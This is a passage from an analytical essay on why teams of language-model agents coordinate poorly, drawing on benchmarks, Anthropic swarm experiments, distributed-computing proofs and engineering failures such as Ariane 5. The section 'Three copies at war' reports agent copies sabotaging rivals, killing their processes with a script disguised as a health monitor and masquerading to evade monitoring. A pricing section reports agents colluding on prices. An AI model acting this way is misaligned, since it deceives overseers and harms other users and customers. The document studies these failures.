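The reported ratio is about 1.1 to 1.3. The overall averages in the table give 63.0/53.4 = 1.18 for independent workers and 53.7/53.4 = 1.01 under an orchestrator.

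The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are for trace-level amplification, which uses the tokens in the records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. Independent workers do not give 17 times as many wrong answers as a single worker. A single worker already fails on more than half the tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often.

It is unclear what the figure of 17.2 means. Independent workers exchange no messages, and they have no coordination failures in Kim and colleagues' classification of errors. They also take only 58 percent more turns than a single worker. Kim and colleagues attribute the high figure to individual mistakes entering the combined output unchecked. This mechanism is plausible, but its effect on factual errors was much smaller. Independent workers made 4.6 percent more factual errors than a single worker, and teams with some form of checking made 22.7 percent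 fewer.

Trace-level amplification also does little to predict success. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 configurations and tested it on held-out ones, where it explained about 37 percent of the variation in scores (R squared = 0.373). A simpler version using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. Adding the coordination measures, the single worker's score and their interactions raised R squared by 0.013, while R squared varied by about 0.17 between test splits. Amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658).

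The statistical model is better at ranking. It picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of the held-out configurations, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. This can help an engineer who knows the type of task, but the model predicts scores poorly for new types of task.

The most reliable finding is that teams stop outperforming a single agent once that agent can solve about 45 percent of the tasks alone. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, single agents solved 52.2 percent, and every kind of team did worse, by 2 to 15 percent. Working in a team may therefore help one generation of models but hinder the next on the same task.

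A more elaborate protocol can also introduce more failures. The rate at which agents overlooked earlier information fell from 24.1 percent for independent workers to 8.3 percent under an orchestrator. But coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, rose from 1.8 percent under an orchestrator to 12.4 percent in hybrid teams.

### Two workers in one codebase

Software work often falls between the financial tasks and the Minecraft recipes, because programmers can write two features separately but the features must fit together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 such tasks, built from 12 open-source libraries. Two copies of a model start from the same code, and each sees the description of only one feature. The features are compatible but tend to require changes to the same or related lines.

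Each worker edits a private copy of the code and can message the other at any time. When both finish, a program merges their changes, and a small model resolves trivial conflicts such as differences in indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single worker gets both descriptions and writes both features.

| Model | One worker | Two workers | Fall in tasks solved |
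|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

In total, the pairs solved 46 percent fewer tasks than the single workers. MiniMax-M2's score fell by the largest proportion, although it was much better at coding than the other two weaker models, so being good at coding did not guarantee cooperating well. The scores are dated because they come from 2025 models.

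In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two workers to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. If each extra worker brought an extra feature, success would have fallen somewhat even if coordination were no harder, because more features had to work at once. For example, if each worker independently succeeded 82.8 percent of the time, two would both succeed 68.6 percent of the time, three would all succeed 57 percent of the time, and four 47 percent. The measured rates for three and four workers are well below that, so coordination probably did get harder.

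The workers spent up to 20 percent of their steps on messages. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models but did not significantly raise the success rate of any. When the first message included a plan, the conflict rate was 29.4 percent, compared with 51.5 percent when it did not. The workers could agree on who would edit which lines but still fail because they had not discussed what values their code should use.

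The prompt may explain part of this. It required workers to prevent merge conflicts by naming exact files and line numbers, and that is what they improved at. Khatua and colleagues had refined the prompt over several rounds with only marginal gains, which suggests that better wording alone would not close the gap.

They also read 50 failed runs by hand to find the causes. In 42 percent, one worker had clearly explained its plan, but the other worked as if that code would not exist. In 32 percent, a worker broke a promise. For example, one promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104, but the check never appeared in the merged program. In the remaining 26 percent, communication broke down, as when a worker asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a case in which one worker warned its partner that adding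 a certain section would make the merge fail. The partner acknowledged the warning and added the section anyway.

Both workers in each pair ran on the same weights, so each was about as well placed as any colleague could be to guess how the other would write code. This didn't help enough, because each worker lacked knowledge of its partner's task and files. The workers shared a vocabulary from the start but still failed to use what their partners told them.

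The model's share of the blame for these failures is less clear than the title of Stanford HAI's article suggests. The protocol kept each worker from seeing its partner's files and merged the code only after both had stopped, so neither could run the tests on the combined program. Carlini's workers, by contrast, fetched and merged each other's changes before uploading their own. Khatua and colleagues suggest that workers paste in the definitions they have agreed on and run checks before declaring the work done. They also contrast the result with human teams but report scores only for models.

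### Forty-five bug hunters and a bad game

In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments with newer models and larger teams. In one, 45 copies received the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each copy had its own virtual machine and could post on a shared forum and review the others' findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were real and new.

A team of Claude Mythos Preview copies found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents running the same model, each assigned to one part of the code and unable to communicate, found 21 using 6.5 million. The team used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, compared with about 310,000 for the separate agents.

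The comparison overstates the team's advantage, though, because about half of the flaws it found lay outside the core code that the separate agents had to search. Within the core code, Anthropic found the cost per flaw comparable. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so using both would be worthwhile. Measuring the forum's contribution would require a test of 45 agents that were just as free to choose where to look but had no forum, and Anthropic reports no such test.

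The team's identical copies built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, although nobody had assigned specialities. The task made this easy, because an agent that missed a flaw did no damage to anyone else's work. The model also mattered. A team of Claude Opus 4.8 copies found 41 flaws.

Building a program whose parts depend on each other is harder. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy browser game. The agents submitted pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone must merge into the main program. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both left most of them unmerged. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

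Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by staying out of each other's files. Anthropic measured code sharing as the proportion of an agent's files that other agents had written, giving more weight to files the agent had written more of. This proportion was very low for both models. Claude Sonnet 5's agents did better, working on the same files relatively often and still merging most of their changes.

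Anthropic tried three prompts. One only told the agents to form teams, another specified the types of team, such as core programming and play testing, and the third made one agent chief executive to assign the work. The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace no human player could follow. So a high rate of merging shows that agents can combine their work, but not that the result is good.

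Yet Opus 4.6 generally resolved such conflicts when it wrote Carlini's compiler. Workers on that project had to merge their changes before they could finish a task, and they had tests to check whether the program still worked. In the game experiment, an agent could leave a conflicting change unmerged and start something else, and there was no such test for whether the game was fun. The team sizes also differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the protocol and the task contributed heavily to Opus 4.6's poor performance on the game.

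### Facts that stay private

Groups of agents can fail even when they only have to talk to each other. Psychologists study this in people with "hidden profile" tasks. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then vote. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option. The facts that favoured the better one were split among them, so each agent knew something the others didn't.

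Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85 percent of 400 trials. Groups of other models did so in 17 to 36 percent, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Most groups did worse than the 50 percent expected from chance because, like human groups, they settled in discussion on what everyone already knew, and agents either never raised the facts that only they had or did not press them.

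The individual agents could solve the problem, so the failure came from dividing the information. A better model reduced the failure, and a better protocol might too, such as one that made every agent post all its facts before any agent could state a preference, but Anthropic reports no such test. A protocol can also make matters worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which a round of mutual criticism led a team to drop a correct minority view.

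Telling agents to trust each other more is a risky remedy. In another experiment, Anthropic had an agent choose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent. The Sonnet models trusted the scouts too much, yet most groups in the hidden-profile task gave a lone dissenter too little weight.

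### Three copies at war

In Anthropic's translation experiment, three copies of one model were each given a different target language, but only one version could end up in use, so sharing information could not remove the conflict. When a copy's work kept disappearing, the copy quickly assumed that someone was sabotaging it, though it was more likely that another user had given another worker a different order. The copies mostly started by fighting, even though copies of one model in nearly identical situations might have been expected to think of this explanation.

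Anthropic found that every model it tested used increasingly aggressive methods, including malicious programs that copied themselves. An Opus 4.6 worker planned to make its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 worker gave a random name to the script that killed its rivals' processes and disguised it as a system health monitor. In some runs, all but one of the copies gave up.

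Newer models were better at ending these fights, but not always at avoiding them. Most four-hour runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, whereas Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens unresolved. Yet copies of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, whose greater skill let them use force sooner, often locked the others out first and only later restored their access and agreed to a truce. Progress in one kind of teamwork did not reliably predict progress in another. Mythos Preview got into these fights even though it had found six times as many security flaws as Opus 4.8 and had built its part of the game by keeping to its own files.

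The users' orders caused this conflict, and the lack of any protocol let it escalate. With a lock file like Carlini's, each worker would have known at the start that another had claimed the program. But only the people who gave the orders could decide which language the program should be in. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the copies stopped and asked for a human to step in.

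## When identical workers make the same choice at the same time

Workers can also get in each other's way without conflicting orders or mistakes. Suppose two copies finish their jobs at the same moment, read the same list of open tasks, and both pick the most urgent one. Each choice is sensible, but one worker's effort is wasted. When Carlini's sixteen workers worked on the Linux kernel, they all fixed the same bug. Network engineers faced this problem long before language models existed, and a 1980 proof shows that greater intelligence alone cannot solve it.

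### Why identical machines cannot elect a leader

The computer scientist Dana Angluin studied networks of machines that have to choose one of themselves as leader. Angluin proved that this is impossible if the machines are identical, the network looks the same from every position, and the machines are deterministic, meaning that the same state and the same incoming messages always produce the same next step. Aspnes, in *Leader election*, gives a short version of the proof. For machines in a ring, each of which can message its two neighbours, it goes like this:

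1. All the machines start in the same state.
2. They run the same program, so they all send the same messages.
3. Each machine therefore receives the same messages as every other machine.
4. Since their states and their incoming messages match, they all move to the same new state.
5. The next round begins with all the machines in one state again, so steps 2 to 4 repeat for ever.

If one machine ever declares itself leader, all of them do so in the same round. The proof holds however sophisticated the program is and however many messages the machines exchange, because each one sends and receives the same messages. Real machines run at slightly different speeds, which can break the tie, but a program that relies on this will fail whenever they run at the same speed.

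The proof also applies to dividing up work. If identical workers could always end up with different tasks from a numbered list, they could call whoever got task 1 the leader.

Identical machines can avoid making the same choice if each has a unique identifier, such as a number, and all follow a rule for using it. In a simple method for machines connected in a ring, each machine sends its number clockwise and passes on only numbers larger than its own. Only the largest number travels the whole ring, so the machine that receives its own number back becomes the leader.

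The other solution is randomness. If each machine flips a coin, they will soon get different results and can use the difference to choose a leader. This can't guarantee a leader by any fixed deadline, because the coins might keep matching, but a long run of ties is very unlikely.

Random back-off is the classic example. In early Ethernet networks, many computers shared one cable, and two that transmitted at once corrupted each other's messages. If both waited exactly one millisecond before trying again, they would collide again. So each computer waited a random number of time slots, and doubled the range it drew from after every collision. With two computers and ranges of 2, 4 and 8 slots, the chances of another collision are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The chance of three more collisions in a row is therefore 1 in 64. Doubling would not help without the random draw, because two computers that both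 waited 1, 2 and then 4 slots would collide every time.

### How much randomness a language model supplies

Language models seem to have the random way out built in, since the software draws each word by chance. But even perfect random draws are a poor way to divide work. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, calculated the best that N workers can do if they choose among K tasks with the same probabilities and without communicating. The chance that they all choose differently is at most

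(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

Two identical workers choosing independently among eight tasks pick different ones at most 7/8 of the time, and they reach this limit when every task is equally likely. The limit holds for any model, any shared prompt and any temperature, the setting that controls how evenly the model draws among possible words. To finish all eight tasks in four rounds, the workers must choose different tasks in every round, and the chance of that is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27 percent. With thirty workers and thirty tasks, the chance that each worker picks a different task in one round is at most about one in 780 billion.

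Real models' random choices are far from even. The 2026 paper *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that a model asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100 answered 42 in 78 percent of calls. Two such copies would give the same number at least 61 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for fair draws. From 1 to 10, the model picked 7 in 97 percent of calls, and its simulated coin flips came up heads 85 percent of the time. When the researchers ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52 percent of calls.

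In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told a model to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. An attacker who has studied the guard would succeed 75 percent of the time if the guard were truly random, but 97 to 99.9 percent of the time against three Gemini models, because each model almost never inspected one of the servers.

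Raising the temperature didn't eliminate the bias, and at very high settings the models failed to answer in the required format. Part of the cause may be the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, the assistant version of Qwen3-8B gave one digit a 66 percent probability, while the raw version gave each digit between 5 and 14 percent.

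The same models did much better when Gu and colleagues gave them a random number and asked them only to convert it. So the random number should come from ordinary software in the harness. Gemini 2.5 Pro also drew digits fairly evenly when it could see all its earlier draws, which suggests that one worker assigning thirty tasks in a row would spread them more evenly than thirty workers choosing separately.

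### Thirty workers and thirty tasks

If thirty workers each choose one of thirty tasks at random, the chance that a given task goes unchosen is (29/30)³⁰, or about 36 percent. They therefore cover about 30 × 0.64 = 19 tasks on average. If they all have the same favourite, they do worse:

| How the workers choose | Tasks covered in the first round |
|---|---|
| Worker 1 takes task 1, worker 2 takes task 2, and so on | 30 |
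| Everyone chooses at random | about 19 |
| 18 choose the same task and the other 12 all choose different ones | 13 |
| 18 choose the same task and the other 12 choose at random | about 11 |

With lock files like Carlini's, the order in which claims arrive distinguishes the workers, as an identifier would. But collisions still waste time. If every free worker tries to claim the first open task on the list, only one succeeds in each round, so assigning thirty tasks to thirty workers takes thirty rounds and produces 435 rejected claims. If the workers instead choose at random among the open tasks, assigning them all takes about four rounds.

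Numbering needs only one round and no messages. But nobody does task 7 if worker 7 crashes, and workers with short tasks sit idle once they finish. A sensible protocol could assign the first tasks by number and use locks for the rest.

### Conformity in Anthropic's experiments

The 18 in the table is the number of agents, out of thirty in Anthropic's game-building experiment, that chose the branch name "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to work together and each create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which computes an image by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures.

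Those agents could talk to each other but still duplicated work. Angluin's proof helps explain why, since exchanging messages is not enough to make identical machines different. Communication helps only if the agents use it to decide who does what.

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always earns a player more in a single round, but everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all defect. Although the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their earnings.

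The most extreme result came from a job queue with limited capacity. Agents with no other way to coordinate wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Each agent had a reason to send requests often because the others did.

It is unclear how much of this happened because the agents were copies. Different models, or people with the same tools, might also flood a queue that has no limit on requests, and Anthropic reports no comparison with either. The branch names are better evidence that copies choose alike, because the agents had many possible names and no reason to prefer one.

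In a pricing game, three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic calls both cases collusion. The first clearly is, but equal prices also arise when sellers compete hard, since each has to match the cheapest. Distinguishing collusion from competition in the second case requires knowing how far prices stayed above the wholesale price, and Anthropic gives no figure. If the second case was collusion, the sellers' similarity helped them at their customers' expense.

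Anthropic expects less conformity outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and run on different models. The difference in models may matter less than it seems. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared answers to open-ended questions from 25 models and found that groups of 50 very similar answers came from about eight different models on average. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the measure counts too many answers as similar. Among pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still passed the similarity threshold. It also found that changing the prompt alone reliably increased variety.

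### Measuring the cost of thinking alike

Two experiments come closer to isolating the effect of workers being identical. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) asked a model and an identical copy to each name any city in the world, and rewarded them only if the names differed. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tested 16 models in games of this kind and found that copies still made the same choice 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people.

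Chong and colleagues ran a repeated game in which eleven players each choose side A or side B. Players on the less popular side gain a point and the rest lose one. If all eleven flipped coins, each would lose about 0.25 points per round on average, because the losing side is always the larger one.

Eleven copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, lost 0.26 points each, about as much as players who flip coins. Eleven copies of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.40 each. In mixed groups, a single Pro agent did 0.11 points better than the Flash-Lite agents, but six Pro agents did 0.33 points worse than the other five players. The Pro agents tended to follow the same rule, so when there were enough of them, they formed the crowd each was trying to avoid.

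This was a small pilot, with one to three runs per setting, so the single Pro agent's advantage could be due to chance. The loss for six agents is more convincing, because it appeared in both runs and because six agents that make the same choice are a majority of the eleven whichever side they pick.

### When likeness helps

The same habit helps when agents need to agree. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who can't communicate often find each other by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out, such as a well-known landmark. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told just to pick an answer, the models matched each other more often than people did. When told to match, they did roughly as well as people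 on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, some of which depended on culture. Models from one family agreed more than a mixed group did.

More reasoning did not improve agreement and sometimes reduced it. After long deliberation, GPT-oss-120B often chose the first option on the list. Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the options, so the first one differed between agents. A shared habit like this produces agreement only if the agents see the options in the same order.

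In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told copies of a model that they were playing against copies of themselves. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for a standard equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. Several small models scored above 0 when the game rewarded matching choices but below −0.5 when it rewarded different choices. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well at both. Two copies with exactly the same input could not reliably choose differently, so these models probably used the fact that one was Player 1 and the other Player 2. The researchers also ran games between two teams of two or three agents each, leaving out the two stronger models to save money. Most of the small models did poorly in these games.

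Agents can also reach agreement by watching each other. Öz's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, published by the news site ScienceAlert in August 2026, describes groups of up to 1,000 agents that converged on a meaningless choice. It reports on *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, which De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia first released in 2024 and later published in *Science Advances*.

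Each group of agents ran on one model and started evenly split between two options labeled with arbitrary letters. At each step the software picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the others with their current choices, and asked it which option to support. The agents had no memory, and they were not told to agree or rewarded for agreeing. The software also swapped the two letters at random so that a preference for one letter could not decide the outcome.

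De Marzo and colleagues found that almost every model followed one formula. Let m be the lead of the first option, as a share of the group. The chance that an agent chooses that option is

P = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the "majority force", which measures how strongly an agent follows the crowd. At β = 0 the agent chooses either option with equal probability. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so that m = 0.2. At β = 1 the agent joins the majority with a probability of 60 percent, which keeps the split about the same. At β = 3.75 the probability is 82 percent, so the majority grows.

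A group of N agents can agree completely within a reasonable time only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models β falls as the group grows, so each model has a maximum group size. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study.

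These agents saw every other agent's choice, so the result shows how well they follow a visible majority. It gives little evidence about whether copies would agree without seeing each other's choices. The choice also had no right answer. De Marzo told Öz that the study shows "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

Agents that meet only in pairs can form conventions too. In a naming game, two agents each pick a name from a short list and are rewarded if the names match, then move on to other partners. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that agents choosing between Q and M settled on M in all 40 runs, while agents choosing between F and J settled on F in only 24 of 40. Critics replied that the models might have known the game from their training data. The researchers responded in 2025 that they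 had deliberately chosen a well-established game to study how a group behaves in it, and stressed that groups could favour one name even when individual agents initially had no preference. An operator who cares which convention the agents adopt should therefore write it into the prompt.

### What a protocol has to add

Making the same choice is useful for file formats, status terms and meeting points, where any option works as long as every worker picks it. It is harmful when workers divide tasks, search for something or compete for limited capacity. One job often involves both kinds of decision, so a protocol has to make workers agree on some things and differ on others.

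Yuan and colleagues tested this with two copies of Qwen3.5-35B that had to collect eight targets in ten steps without communicating. Some targets could be collected only by one agent alone, and others only by both together. One copy was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower". With only these labels and no random sampling, the pair never completed the task when the agents had to split up. They had different labels but no rule for which label should go to which target.

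| Instruction | Success when agents must split up | Success when agents must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| Predict your partner's choice and respond to it | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| Work out what each target needs, then take your role's share | 99.3% | 100% |

When a copy predicts what another copy will do, it mostly repeats its own reasoning. The predictions were more than 90 percent accurate when the agents had to meet, but only about 30 percent accurate when they had to split up. The third instruction worked because the copies were similar enough to derive the same division of the targets, and each then used its label to identify its own part.

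Workers given random numbers also need a rule for using them. Chong and colleagues gave each player a private random number and said it could use the number however it liked or ignore it. The numbers did not restore the strong model's advantage. Its choices matched a simple rule, A for numbers below one half and B otherwise, in only 58 percent of calls, against 50 percent expected by chance. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, built the rule into the design of small learning agents. Each agent draws a random number, shows it to the others, and takes account only of agents with higher numbers. In a game that rewarded two agents only for choosing differently, this raised success from about 50 to 100 percent.

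Strong language models sometimes discover these rules for themselves. In *LoopBench*, Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) placed agents in a ring and asked each to choose between two colours so that it differed from its neighbours. All the agents started with the same colour, so they tended to switch together and clash again. OpenAI's o3 learned to wait a turn before switching. In a brief test, GPT-5.1 let the agent with the smallest number switch. Weaker models stayed stuck, but o3-mini escaped in two of three trials when given o3's notes. A simple program that updated its colour with a probability of 0.3 came closer to the best colouring than o3 on all three rings, although o3 was steadier once it had found a good one. So even where a model can work out a rule, it may be easier to supply one.

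When a queue is crowded, the harness could enforce random back-off. A worker that waits about one second after its first rejection and doubles the wait each time makes around 12 requests in the first hour, compared with 108,000 if it retried 30 times a second. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on such practices, and notes that this depends on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. A limit in the queue's own software would not depend on either.

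## Why redundant workers fail together

When workers would choose the same task, a protocol can send them to different ones. Workers who make the same mistake on the same task are harder to deal with, because their answers agree and nothing looks wrong. Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and rockets have studied this problem for decades, since they rely on backup parts to take over when one part fails.

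### Two identical units on one rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded on June 4, 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference units, devices that measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a backup, with identical hardware and software. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), by the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, traces the accident through these steps:

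1. Both units calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold a number above 32,767.
2. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number became too large and the conversion failed.
3. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The backup shut down first.
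4. The active unit shut down for the same reason within one data cycle, or 72 milliseconds, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.
5. The active unit's last output was a diagnostic code. The main computer interpreted it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned sharply, the air tore its boosters loose, and this triggered the self-destruct system.

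Neither unit was broken, and the calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had let it run into the flight because it helped Ariane 4 resume an interrupted countdown, which had happened once, in 1989. They had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload.

The Board traced the shutdown rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. A backup works well against those because two units rarely break in the same second. But the overflow was a design fault. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that copying a component also copies its design faults, so an input that triggers one makes all the copies fail together. Similarly, a spare copy of a language model protects an operator if a server crashes, but not if the model misreads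 a sentence.

The shutdown rule turned a harmless error into a disaster. In ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the Board said sensors should always keep sending their best available data. A coordination protocol that requires every worker to halt after any unexpected error carries a similar risk, because one malformed file could stop them all.

Testing the units on Ariane 5's trajectory could have prevented the accident, but their specification left the trajectory out and nobody ran the test. The software's good record on Ariane 4 was little evidence that it would work on a rocket with a different flight path. A protocol's record on one kind of job may be equally weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

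### The floor under redundancy

Nuclear engineers have a simple way to estimate how much common causes reduce the value of spare parts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it in *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) as the beta-factor model. Let Q be the probability that one component fails, and β the share of its failures that come from a cause which strikes the whole group. Then

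Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

where (1 − β)Q covers the failures that happen to one component alone and βQ covers those that happen to all.

Suppose a worker gets 5 percent of tasks wrong, and three workers vote on each answer. If their errors are independent, the vote fails when two or three of them are wrong:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7 percent

Now suppose that a fifth of each worker's errors have a common cause, so β = 0.2. All three are then wrong together on 1 percent of tasks, and each makes separate errors on about 4 percent. The separate errors defeat the vote on another 0.5 percent of tasks, for a total of about 1.5 percent. Larger votes help only with the separate errors:

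| Workers voting | Wrong answers if errors are independent | Wrong answers if a fifth of errors are common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 1.0% |

Adding workers cannot bring the error rate below βQ, which is 1 percent here. Voting can therefore reduce errors by a factor of at most 1/β, which is five here. An operator with five workers would gain almost nothing by adding more, but would nearly halve the error rate by removing half of the common causes.

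Nuclear plant operators in the United States have mostly replaced the beta factor with models that have more parameters, because the beta factor ignores causes that affect only part of a group. Such causes matter when three workers vote, since two wrong workers can outvote the third. The NRC still considers the beta factor useful when data are scarce, as they are for teams of language-model agents.

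The NRC also says that components can fail together when they share service conditions, an environment, a design or manufacturer, or maintenance. Copies of one model often share all four, because they do similar tasks, run in one harness, have the same weights and are updated at the same time. Components that differ in one respect may still share another. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, pumps driven by electric motors and pumps driven by steam turbines both failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft. Similarly, two different language models could fail together because they share a harness.

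Correlation gives another measure of how much redundancy is worth. Suppose n workers each estimate a quantity, such as the cost of a project, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent workers. This is the effective number of workers. At r = 0.3, ten workers count as 2.7 and 100 workers as about 3.3, so the extra ninety add about as much as half an independent worker. Even an unlimited number would count as only 1/r. Copies that split a job into separate pieces do not lose their value in this way. The formula applies when they all answer the same question.

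### Some inputs are hard for everyone

An obvious remedy for identical software failing together is to have separate teams write programs for the same specification and choose the output by vote. Engineers have called this N-version programming since 1978. Because the teams do not talk to each other, one might expect their programs to fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that this expectation is almost always wrong. They imagined all the programs that teams might write for a specification. Let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on input x, which measures how hard x is. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². To find how often they fail together in use, take the average over all inputs, written E:

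E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The term E[θ]² is the predicted rate of joint failure if failures were independent. Var(θ) measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it can't be negative. So unless every input is equally hard, the programs fail together more often than independent ones would.

Suppose two programs never fail on 99 percent of inputs and each fails half the time on the other 1 percent. Each program fails on 0.5 percent of all inputs, and both fail together on 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.25 percent. That is a hundred times the rate if their failures were independent, which would be 0.005², or 0.0025 percent. When one program fails, the input must be from that 1 percent, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 0.5 percent to 50 percent.

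A majority vote would not help at all here, because on the hard inputs a wrong majority is as likely as a right one. Small changes in difficulty make a large difference:

| Share of programs that fail on the hard 1% of inputs | One program fails | Vote of three fails | Very large vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40% | 0.35% | almost never |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 60% | 0.60% | 0.65% | 1.00% |

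Voting helps on inputs that most programs get right and hurts on inputs that most get wrong. The floor in the beta-factor model is an extreme case, where some inputs make every program fail.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real programs, so they used invented distributions of difficulty. In one they considered realistic, a single program failed on about two inputs in 10,000. Five programs with a vote failed about a hundred times less often, but would have failed more than 100,000 times less often if their failures had been independent. Getting below one failure in a billion would take seventeen programs, instead of the five that would be enough with independent failures.

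Their model may describe copies of a language model better than it describes programmers. Let θ(x) now be the probability that one run of the language model gets task x wrong. If several copies receive the same prompt and don't communicate, the software draws each copy's words separately, so their errors on that task are independent. Across many tasks, their errors are still correlated because some tasks are harder for the language model than others.

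If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, its probability θ of being right is either 0 or 1 for each task, and extra copies help no more than Ariane's backup did. If answers are sampled randomly, a vote can correct some errors, but generally only on tasks that the model usually gets right. On open-ended questions, a vote can sometimes succeed even when most runs are wrong, because a right answer that appears in 40 percent of runs can still be the most common one if the wrong answers are all different.

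θ is also easier to measure for a language model than for ordinary software. Littlewood and colleagues point out that measuring it for a new program would require many separately written versions, which nobody could afford. The operator of a language model can run it fifty times on each of a few hundred tasks with known answers, and see where a vote would improve the results and where it would make them worse.

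That measurement is more informative than the correlation r. In the example with β = 0.2, any two workers have a correlation of about 0.19, and even a vote among a huge number of workers fails on 1 percent of tasks. Another team's workers might make no errors on 78 percent of tasks and err 23 percent of the time on the rest. Each would still get about 5 percent of tasks wrong, with a correlation of about 0.19. But each worker would be more likely to be right than wrong on every task, so a large enough vote would almost never fail. This difference supports Eckhardt and Lee's doubt that a single correlation could capture how programs fail together.

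### When different methods help

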